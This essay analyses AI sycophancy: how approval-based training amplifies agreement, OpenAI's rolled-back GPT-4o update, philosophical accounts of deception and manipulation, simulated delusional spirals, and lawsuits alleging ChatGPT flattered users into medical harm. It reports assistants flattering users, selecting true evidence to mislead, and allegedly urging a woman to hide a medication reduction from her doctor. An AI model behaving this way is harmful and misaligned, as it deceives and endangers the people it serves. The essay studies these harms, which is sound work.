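# Who is harmed by AI sycophancy: the misinformed user, the manipulated user and third parties

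## What AI sycophancy is and two ways of saying what is wrong with it

AI sycophancy is the tendency of AI assistants such as ChatGPT to agree with, praise or validate users because the users want it, beyond what facts or reasons support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found the behaviour widespread in leading systems. According to Fortune (2026), the study tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

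Almost everyone who writes about AI sycophancy treats it as a fault, but they agree less on what kind of fault it is, and so on whom it harms. One answer is a user who now believes something false. Another is a user who has stopped thinking the matter through. Sycophancy also harms some people who never spoke to the assistant.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy into three types. Informational sycophancy is agreement with a false claim, as when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the assistant confirms it. Cognitive sycophancy is agreement with a poor judgement. In the paper's example, a student who has failed one exam concludes that their future is ruined, and the assistant replies that this is probably right. Affective sycophancy is the uncritical validation of a feeling, as when a user is furious with a colleague and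 the assistant says that anyone would be just as angry.

Du and colleagues also predict which sycophantic answers will do the most damage. They imagine a user who plans to put a whole retirement fund into one cryptocurrency. Bland approval might do little damage, but approval that cites the user's expertise in finance and careful attention to the markets would do more, because it gives the user a personal reason to trust a bad idea. They expect less damage if the assistant agrees but then asks what makes the user so confident. They offer these predictions as propositions for others to test.

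Sycophancy differs from hallucination, in which a model produces information with no grounding in reality or in its data. A sycophantic answer may be accurate, but it is shaped to suit the user. The philosophers Eisikovits and Turner point out in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* that tact is not sycophancy either, since an assistant can be gentle and still deliver bad news.

Some researchers define sycophancy more broadly than others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists earlier studies that measured agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's side in a personal conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user had framed a problem. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses a narrower definition, counting only answers that affirm a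 user's stated belief regardless of whether it is correct. It tests for this by asking a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe, and checking whether the model moves towards the wrong answer. This measurement is clean, but it makes a false belief part of the definition, so it would miss the case of the angry employee.

### How training on approval produces it

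Developers train assistants partly on human approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices as a score, and the developer then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. If these people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views, the training rewards agreement. They do seem to prefer such answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred, and Anthropic's researchers, quoted in Fortune, concluded that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses".

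Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes things worse. Take a question that reveals a user's false belief. Before this stage of training, the model agrees with the belief with probability p and corrects it with probability 1 − p. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. The rate of agreement therefore changes by

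p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average multiplier among agreeing answers, m₀ the average among correcting answers, and Z the average over all of them. Suppose the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, with m₁ at 1.5 and m₀ at 1. Agreement then rises to about 39%.

So agreement grows exactly when agreeing answers have the larger average multiplier. If the model almost never agrees with the user's error before training, so that p is close to zero, its behaviour hardly changes. When training pressure is weak, comparing average scores is enough to tell whether agreement will grow. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average, because the multiplier grows exponentially with the score. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and caused behaviour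 to drift in every configuration they considered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case followed this pattern fairly closely. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect, and on Monday they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

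OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

According to OpenAI, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, and nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

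OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note on the same episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour plainly contradicted the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models, which has a section against sycophancy.

The users in the trial liked the update, so their approval could not reveal the problem. If sycophancy harmed them, they did not report the harm, and any account of it has to explain how that is possible. There are two main accounts.

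### The honesty framing and the manipulation framing

On the honesty framing, sycophancy is wrong because it gives the user a false or misleading picture. OpenAI's wording leans toward this framing. Its shorter note described GPT-4o's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and listed stronger guardrails for honesty among the remedies. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) places the failure at the boundary between social alignment (roughly, getting along with the user) and epistemic integrity (roughly, sticking to what the evidence supports).

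A simple example is an assistant that confirms a user's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the framing also covers cases where the assistant says nothing false. Someone who asks whether a plan is sound wants the answer to depend on the plan. If the assistant would have approved a bad plan as readily as a good one, its approval is no evidence that the plan is sound, yet the user becomes more confident. Even when the approval happens to be correct, it misleads the user about how much weight it deserves. Flattery between people often works this way too. Du and colleagues note that flattery can amplify partial truths and play down faults without outright falsehood.

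Eisikovits and Turner extend the point to self-knowledge. People who hear all day how insightful they are get worse at spotting their own weaknesses, so they form a false picture of themselves too. On this framing, the person harmed is the misinformed user, who holds a false or overconfident belief because of a sycophantic answer. That user would not complain in a trial, since people do not usually notice that they are wrong.

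On the manipulation framing, sycophancy is wrong because it influences users by bypassing or weakening their own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups theories of manipulation into three rough families: influence that bypasses or undermines reason, trickery, and pressure. It quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Sycophancy plausibly fits this definition, since *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research which found that users are unlikely to notice it while it is happening.

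This framing covers some cases that the honesty framing handles less well. Several trickery theories allow that manipulation can give a person an inappropriate emotion without a false belief, as when the assistant stokes the employee's anger. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher in the Stanford survey, also counts it as manipulation to get someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. On his view, a user led to a sensible decision by praise still has a complaint. The injured party is the user who has lost some deliberative autonomy, the ability to weigh reasons and reach one's own decisions.

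Many definitions of manipulation, however, require intention, and Du and colleagues stress that AI systems have none. A model is agreeable because of its training, not because it wants something as a human flatterer does. Supporters of the manipulation framing can point to the company's motives instead. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, users preferred and trusted the sycophantic answers, which gives developers a reason to keep them. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) similarly notes that some companies have withdrawn overly agreeable models after public concern, but that the commercial pressure to build engaging ones remains.

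Some researchers therefore class sycophancy as a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users towards choices that serve the company and that they would not otherwise make. US state attorneys general have used the term in a letter to AI companies. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that warns people about manipulative chatbots, defines the sycophantic pattern as hollow flattery about the user. To check the paper's test material, two people looked for dark patterns in scripted conversations. One person recognised five of the seven sycophantic messages, and the other recognised six. People who are looking for flattery can apparently find most of it, which fits the finding that ordinary users, who are not looking, tend to miss it.

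Users disagree about why AI models are sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many saw a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, while many others attributed sycophancy to how the models are built and trained. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is more cautious and distinguishes sycophancy from manipulation. It defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose, which excludes persuasion by good reasons. On this account, sycophancy may create an opportunity for manipulation, because agreeable replies keep a person talking and confiding.

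Many texts combine the two framings. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary describes sycophancy in a single sentence as undermining autonomy and encouraging users to accept comforting falsehoods. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of documented harms, has "Manipulation and Deception" as one entry, alongside financial harm, medical harm, emotional dependence and delusional thinking. Nearly all of these harms fall on the user. Both framings locate the fault in the exchange between the assistant and the user, so neither gives a reason to look for harm to anyone else.

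### One case with three candidate victims

A harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong violates what someone is owed, whether or not it leaves them worse off. For example, a stranger who walks across a lawn without permission wrongs the owner but does almost no damage. A shop that wins customers from its neighbour by selling better bread harms the neighbour but wrongs nobody.

Now suppose that a manager at a firm that makes electric heaters wants to skip the last round of safety tests in order to meet a delivery date. The manager describes the plan to an AI assistant, lets it show that the decision is nearly made, and asks for confirmation. The assistant calls the plan decisive and well judged. The heaters ship, and one of them burns a customer. There are three candidates for the injured party, two of whom are the same person:

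- The manager, as a misinformed user, who believes that the plan is safer than it is.
- The manager, as someone whose reasoning the praise cut short. There were doubts to work through, and the assistant made it easy to stop.
- The customer, a third party: someone whom the user's action affects and who was never in the conversation.

Small changes to the story show that these can occur separately. If no heater fails, the customer is no worse off, but the manager has still been given a misleading answer and nudged to stop thinking. The manager might even earn a bonus for the early delivery, and could then claim to have been wronged without being harmed. Or suppose the manager never believed the assistant and only wanted a written endorsement to show the board. Then the manager has no false belief and has lost no autonomy. But if the endorsement got the plan approved, the sycophantic answer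 still contributed to the customer's burns.

The customer is plainly harmed, but it is much less clear whether the assistant's developer has also wronged the customer, because the flattery was aimed at someone else. Lawyers know this problem from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, a 1928 New York case. A railway employee carelessly jostled a passenger, who dropped a package that turned out to contain explosives. The blast knocked heavy scales onto Helen Palsgraf at the other end of the station. Chief Judge Cardozo ruled that Palsgraf could not recover damages, because a person can sue only for "a wrong personal to her" and not for a breach of duty to somebody else.

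In *What Is a Tort?*, Ramakrishnan (2026) rejects that picture of the law, holding that liability usually rests on moral responsibility for damage that infringes a person's right against injury, and that a defendant can owe compensation to someone they never mistreated. On this account, the burned customer would not need to show that the sycophantic answer wronged them personally. The injury would still have to be foreseeable, since virtually every legal system refuses negligence claims for injuries that nobody could have expected. A heater company can easily foresee a burn, but it is harder to say how far a company that supplies only the assistant should have foreseen it.

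## The user who is given a false picture

On the honesty framing, sycophancy harms the user in four steps. The assistant makes a statement, the user comes to believe something false because of it, the user acts on that belief, and the action leaves the user worse off. The third step is called reliance, and most legal claims for false statements require it. The heater manager's case includes all four steps if the praise made the plan look safe, the manager skipped the tests for that reason, and the firm then fired the manager over the burned customer. If a step is missing, it is harder to say that the statement harmed the user, though it may still have wronged them.

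### From a statement to a loss

An assistant's tone affects how often it makes false statements. In the warmth study that *Nature* published in April 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They compared the warm and original versions on medical questions, false information and conspiracy theories, using more than 400,000 responses. The warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

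The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time across the tasks, and warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, according to Khaleej Times' *Friendly AI chatbots more prone to errors, new study finds* (2026). The increase was largest, at 11.9 points, when users said they were sad, according to The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*.

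*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the study's preprint, includes the instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer style. They call for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but also for keeping every factual detail unchanged, so nobody asked these models for falsehoods. Retraining alone does not explain the errors either, since models that the researchers trained to sound colder stayed as accurate as the originals. But the study graded answers and did not follow anyone who read them, so it does not show how the errors affected users.

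Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports Sundar's explanation that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's own question. Tools for checking the answer restored some scepticism. A friendly manner may therefore both make errors more common and make people more likely to believe them.

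Some users do not believe the assistant at all, so it does not leave them with a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them. Some became more sceptical, as they would with a human yes-man, while others accepted the flattery or even liked it.

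A more awkward problem is that the user of a sycophantic assistant usually held the false belief already. The manager favoured skipping the tests before opening the chat window. The assistant can still make the user more confident and remove a chance of correction. Whether that counts as an injury depends on whether we compare the manager's beliefs after the answer with what they were before, in which case they may be little worse, or with what they would have been after an honest answer, in which case they may be much worse.

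The third step fails if the user would have acted the same way without the false belief. Perhaps the manager faced a ruinous penalty for late delivery and would have shipped the heaters whatever the assistant wrote. In that case, the manager had a false belief and a customer was burned, but the belief did not cause the burn.

### Misleading with true statements

The honesty framing also covers misleading answers that contain nothing false. In the warmth study, the Oxford researchers asked one of their warm models whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. It replied that opinions differ, and that some people believe in the landings while others have doubts. This accurately describes what people think, but it is a badly misleading answer to the question of whether the landings were real.

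Selection can mislead even more thoroughly. Suppose there are ten true reports on a user's business idea, four in favour and six against. The reports are independent, and each favourable one doubles the odds that the idea will work, while each unfavourable one halves them. The user starts with odds of 1 to 1.

- After all ten reports, the odds are 2⁴ to 2⁶, or 1 to 4. The probability that the idea will work is 20%.
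- After the four favourable reports alone, the odds are 16 to 1, and the probability is about 94%.

An assistant that passes on only the four favourable reports has said nothing false, and each report deserves the weight that the user gives it. But the user mistakenly treats the four as a fair sample. A user who knew that ten reports existed, and that the assistant would hold back any unfavourable ones, could work out that the other six were unfavourable and return to 20%.

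The assistant made no false statement, but it misled the user, who puts savings into an idea with a one-in-five chance of success. A rule against misleading people would cover this harm, but it is harder to apply than a rule against false statements, because every answer leaves something out and brevity is not deceit. One workable test is to ask what the assistant would have shown a user who hoped the idea would fail. If it would have passed on only the six unfavourable reports, that user would have put the probability below 2%. The available reports are the same in both cases, so the difference between the two users' estimates comes entirely from what each wanted to hear.

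### When the user reasons well

The business example assumes a user who weighs evidence perfectly, so the user's mistake does not come from carelessness. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a more general result about such users in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They model the user as a Bayesian, who gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each new piece of evidence.

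The user has some initial data d₀, picks a hypothesis h* with probability p(h* | d₀), and shares it with a chatbot. A fair chatbot ignores h* and returns examples of how the world actually works. Over many rounds the user then homes in on the truth, provided that it is among the hypotheses under consideration. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its next example, d₁, from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect to see if the user were right. The user does not know this and updates as though the example came from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might pick and the examples they might receive, the result is

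E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief doesn't change, because the chatbot's examples follow exactly the pattern that the users' own beliefs predicted. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit h* and becomes more certain of it. If 30 users in 100 start with the right hypothesis, about 30 will finish with it, and nearly everyone will be more confident.

Batista and Griffiths then tried this on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example also fits narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another set of three numbers, and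 the researchers varied how it chose them.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its examples were valid under the true rule, so the effect came from which examples it chose rather than from false information. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but was given no instructions about choosing numbers, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Praise alone does not seem to be what held people back.

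Some of the differences in the table are less certain than they look. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting a guess was not statistically significant, though the difference between random numbers and the ordinary chatbot was much clearer. In the random group, 16.1% of people left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, which makes the confidence figures harder to compare. The task was also a five-minute puzzle for a small fixed payment, and no one lost anything by getting it wrong.

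The experiment also measured the effect on users who already held the belief. The ordinary chatbot left participants only about five points more confident than they were at the start, but about 62 points more confident than the random numbers did, usually in a wrong guess. A user who brought the mistaken belief to the conversation therefore has a serious complaint if the assistant owed them a fair answer, but hardly any if it only had to avoid making things worse.

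Chandra and colleagues study delusional spiralling, in which someone becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief after extended conversations with a chatbot. They cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project. One case is that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who within weeks came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

Their simulated user is again a perfect reasoner and starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round the user voices support for one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π it answers sycophantically, reporting whatever evidence will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully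 reports one of the two pieces at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

This almost never happened with a fair chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with a fully sycophantic one. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the fair chatbot. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate of 50% to 70% for sycophancy in leading models.

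They then barred the chatbot from inventing evidence. Spirals became less common but did not disappear, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. In the model, when the user voices the false opinion, a fair chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can pick the more agreeable of two true pieces of evidence, and at least one supports the false opinion 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The user therefore receives more evidence for the false opinion than against it, although all of it is true.

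Warning the user also helped, though again not completely. The researchers gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot picks its answers, so the user only had to work out the value of π during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 they remained significantly more common than with a fair chatbot. Above that, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to discount it. The chatbot restricted to true statements was more dangerous to a warned user than the one that could invent evidence, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder to detect. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

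The simulated user has no source of information apart from the chatbot, so spirals must be more likely than for someone who can consult friends. The model is therefore better evidence about which remedies fail to protect some users than about how many people will be harmed. It still gives a reason not to blame misinformed users for poor reasoning, and it suggests that a general warning about flattery would not always protect them.

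### The Wan and Winters lawsuits

Two lawsuits from 2026 allege that ChatGPT misinformed a user who then suffered direct physical harm. Neither family's account has been proved in court.

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had taken epilepsy medication for several years. After Amazon told her it would lay her off, she worried that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find work. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the medication, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). She died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for coming off the drug, advised her to keep it from her doctor, and told her that her symptoms were part of recovery.

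Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 270,000 of Wan's messages. The newspaper found that she had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. The chatbot sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not.

OpenAI could argue that Wan already believed in the plan, since it was her own idea, and would have gone ahead anyway. But the 158 expressions of concern suggest that she was undecided, because people who have made up their minds do not usually keep asking. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her neurologist told the newspaper he would not have considered taking her off the drug. She would therefore have had to find support for the plan elsewhere.

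The last step is also uncertain. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication. The parents claim the reduction contributed to the death. The National Law Review cautions that studies of sycophancy do not establish what caused Wan's death, and Business Standard makes the same point about the *Nature* study. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

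In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in July, Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, alleges that GPT-4o attributed his repeated dizzy spells to a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to recover at home in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it told him he was doing something "incredibly brave". Hours before his emergency, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it assured him that this was very likely nothing dangerous. He then had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. He survived, and his doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement.

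If Winters can prove this, his case contains every step from the false reassurance to the injury. He also says that he lost his job and his home, according to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*. There is still room for doubt about whether he relied on ChatGPT. Emergency staff had examined him after an earlier episode and found that he appeared stable, and the dizziness made it hard to leave the chair. OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'* notes that the company's terms also tell users not to treat its answers as their only source of truth. These warnings imply that Winters should not have relied on ChatGPT, but they don't show whether he did.

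Only part of what Winters describes is sycophancy. He says the chatbot gave him the diagnosis, so that looks more like ordinary bad medical advice. Its praise for staying away from hospital fits the term much better, because it endorsed a choice he was defending against other people. The misinformed user can complain about both, but a developer could stop the flattery without preventing the false diagnosis. Winters also alleges that ChatGPT undermined his ability to make sound decisions, which is a complaint about harm to his independent judgement rather than about any particular false belief.

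### Kant and Mill on whom a lie wrongs

The honesty framing can extend beyond the user, because some philosophers have held that a lie wrongs more people than the one who hears it. Immanuel Kant argued this in his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, using the case of a murderer who comes to your door and asks where your friend is hiding. Kant thought that lying would do the murderer no injustice, since the murderer has no right to force an answer out of you. But he thought it would still wrong humanity in general, because lies make people's declarations less believable and so weaken the contracts and rights that depend on them.

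Kant's account of lying would cover a sycophantic falsehood that did not harm the user, even one the user never believed. It applies less well to true statements selected to mislead. In his lectures on ethics, Kant allowed that someone may pack a suitcase so that onlookers wrongly conclude that he is leaving on a journey, since packing declares nothing. An assistant that passes on only selected true reports does make declarations, but none of them is false. It is also unclear who has lied, since a model is not a moral agent in Kant's sense and the company behind it did not choose the particular sentence.

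In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that even an unintentional departure from the truth does something towards "weakening the trustworthiness of human assertion", and he thought social well-being largely rested on that trustworthiness. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill when this would spare them a great evil. That exception would not excuse the reassurance Winters describes, because by Winters's own account it exposed him to the danger.

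Mill counts damage to trust as a real harm, but the users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* trusted the sycophantic answers more. Trust might fall later, once enough people have acted on flattery and regretted it. Someone might then ignore a sound warning from an assistant because earlier flattery had made its assurances worthless. That person would be a victim of sycophancy, but nobody could trace the loss to any one flattering answer.

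Kant and Mill give the customer with the burned hand no stronger claim than a stranger who never bought a heater. For Kant, the false assurance to the manager wrongs the customer only as a member of humanity. For Mill, it harms the customer's interest in being able to trust what people say, which everyone shares.

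## The user whose own thinking is weakened

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing father. She knows the salary, her father's prognosis and the price of flights. She lets an AI assistant see that she leans towards going, and it replies that going would be a brave choice. That settles it for her, and she goes. The job pays well, and she never regrets going.

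This user has no false belief and has lost no money, so under the honesty framing she has suffered little harm. Yet she stopped weighing the decision sooner than she would have without the assistant's praise. Under the manipulation framing, that harms her deliberative autonomy. A supporter of this view has to explain how the praise differs from ordinary encouragement and exactly what the user lost.

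### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, so whether she was manipulated would depend on what she noticed. She would be a victim if she took the praise for an assessment and didn't realise that the assistant would have praised staying just as warmly. Because the definition concerns what the target can notice, it could cover an influence that nobody intended, though they also write of "imposing" a hidden influence, which suggests that somebody imposes it. Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different problem, which is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though their targets usually notice them. The definition would also exclude blatant flattery, however well it worked.

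Other philosophers look at what the influence does to a person's reasoning. A sycophantic assistant doesn't literally bypass reason, as a subliminal advertisement might, because it usually offers reasons and users think about them. Counting any non-rational influence as bypassing reason would be too broad, since it would include dressing up for a job interview. Noggle finds more appeal in accounts where the victim still reasons but does it worse. Moti Gorin describes influence that "deliberately" fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo describes "intentionally" exploiting someone's ability to respond to reasons so that they respond badly.

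This describes well what praise can do, since praise can give someone a reason to stop looking. But if nobody at the company meant to spoil anyone's reasoning, Gorin and Renzo cannot call the user manipulated, even though her reasoning is in the same state either way. It is also unclear which reasons count. If the woman's reasons include a wish to feel better about leaving, an answer that makes her feel better does track one of them.

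Michael Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. On his account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used reveals reasons for it. The victim is moved by whatever method happens to work. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that counterexamples have badly undermined definitions based on hidden influence or bypassed rationality, and that the popular view of manipulation as trickery also fails.

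Klenk's account most clearly allows that a user can be manipulated even when nobody meant to mislead anyone. Training on approval fits the account fairly well, because an answer can score highly for giving a good reason or for complimenting the user, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. A model presumably has no attitudes, so the carelessness would have to be the company's. OpenAI came close to such carelessness when it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, though a company that treats approval as evidence of helpfulness is not wholly indifferent to users' reasons.

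The account oddly implies that if two users receive the same flattering answer, one from a company that ignored the problem and the other from a company that tested for it thoroughly but missed a case, only the first user has been manipulated. Noggle mentions philosophers who avoid this by allowing that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, or that they exert "manipulation-like" influences. The label may not matter much to who is harmed, since the damage to a user's reasoning does not depend on the developer's state of mind. It matters more to whether anyone wronged the user and what would have to be proved in court.

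### What a user can lose without being wrong

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might falsely convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might also pressure them to rank economic needs above the environment when that isn't what they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. They could adopt values that aren't theirs, or submit a comment they don't agree with, even if they have every fact about the forest right and lose no money.

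Sycophancy is usually mild, but someone who has just heard that their reasoning is excellent has less reason to recheck it. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions that develop in conversation with AI, suggests that feeling understood and validated may itself capture a person's thinking, whatever they believe. If the same is true of people without delusions, praise could stop someone from checking a decision even if the AI endorses nothing false.

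The user may also hear less disagreement. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, one researcher argues that friction with other people feels unpleasant but teaches us something. Katherine Atwell, who studies AI sycophancy at Northeastern University, worries in the same article that people will default to AI models rather than talk to anyone. A user who has stopped consulting friends has nobody to point out that they've also stopped checking the AI's answers.

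Losing a skill harms users when the skill is part of seeing the world accurately, working out what they value, or acting on those values. Deciding what you owe your father is such a skill, so losing practice at it is a harm. Forgetting how to format a letter is harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the similar example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, but are no less empowered for it.

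In a February 2026 paper on the ethics of AI sycophancy, Eisikovits and Turner argue that it does both epistemic and moral harm. Epistemic harm damages people's capacity to know the truth. A general asking about a division's readiness, or someone choosing a medical procedure, will make a worse decision if an adviser tells them what they hope to hear. Most people harmed in this way are misinformed users.

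The abstract of Turner's talk in Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium* describes AI sycophancy as an Aristotelian vice that can take an obsequious or a flattering form. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the obsequious person only wants to please, while the flatterer hopes to profit. By this distinction, the model looks obsequious, and a company that earns money from the model's charm looks more like the flatterer.

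Aristotle also thought that real friendship rests on trust and equality. Eisikovits and Turner argue that a sycophant can offer neither, because he hides the truth and puts himself beneath the other person. A user may well answer that she never wanted that sort of friendship from software. But they also claim that sycophantic chatbots teach people the wrong habits for human relationships, which are full of boredom and disagreement. That claim is harder to dismiss, because a user who becomes worse at putting up with other people has lost something even if no answer misled her. Eisikovits and Turner argue for this effect but do not measure it. They extend the argument to liberal democracies, where the public is harmed if officials and citizens can't identify the truth and act on it.

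Sarah Buss, another philosopher in Noggle's survey, doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy, because it does not take away the target's choice and usually depends on the target making one. The woman with the job offer did decide for herself. One reply is that false beliefs and other faulty mental states make people less able to achieve their own ends, which is a loss of autonomy in some sense. This reply fits a misinformed user, but the woman had her facts right and got what she wanted. Her complaint depends on the stronger claim that autonomy includes weighing a decision properly, which not everyone will accept.

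### Moral dilemmas in the laboratory

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, tested how sycophancy affects people facing a choice with no correct answer. Their 31 participants, who all spoke with the AI in Korean, each considered three dilemmas: whether to report a friend who had confessed to a hit-and-run for which an innocent man was facing trial, whether to tell a friend that her fiancé was cheating, and whether to spend their own wedding savings on a sibling living on the streets.

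Participants chose an option, rated their confidence, and then discussed the dilemma with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model different instructions for each dilemma. In one conversation it praised the participant's choice and criticised the alternative, which the researchers call active sycophancy. In another it was passively sycophantic, avoiding judgement and stressing that the decision was the participant's own. In the neutral conversation it described the pros and cons of both options and encouraged the participant to reconsider.

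Participants changed their choice in only three of 93 sessions (3.2%). Confidence rose by 9.0 points out of 100 after active sycophancy, 8.4 after passive sycophancy and 4.7 after the neutral conversation. Participants also rated how open-minded they had been, on scales from 1 to 7. On the scale for avoiding dogmatism, the average was 4.09 for active sycophancy, 4.29 for passive sycophancy and 5.18 for the neutral conversations. One participant said that active sycophancy "made me focus only on the one thought I had chosen".

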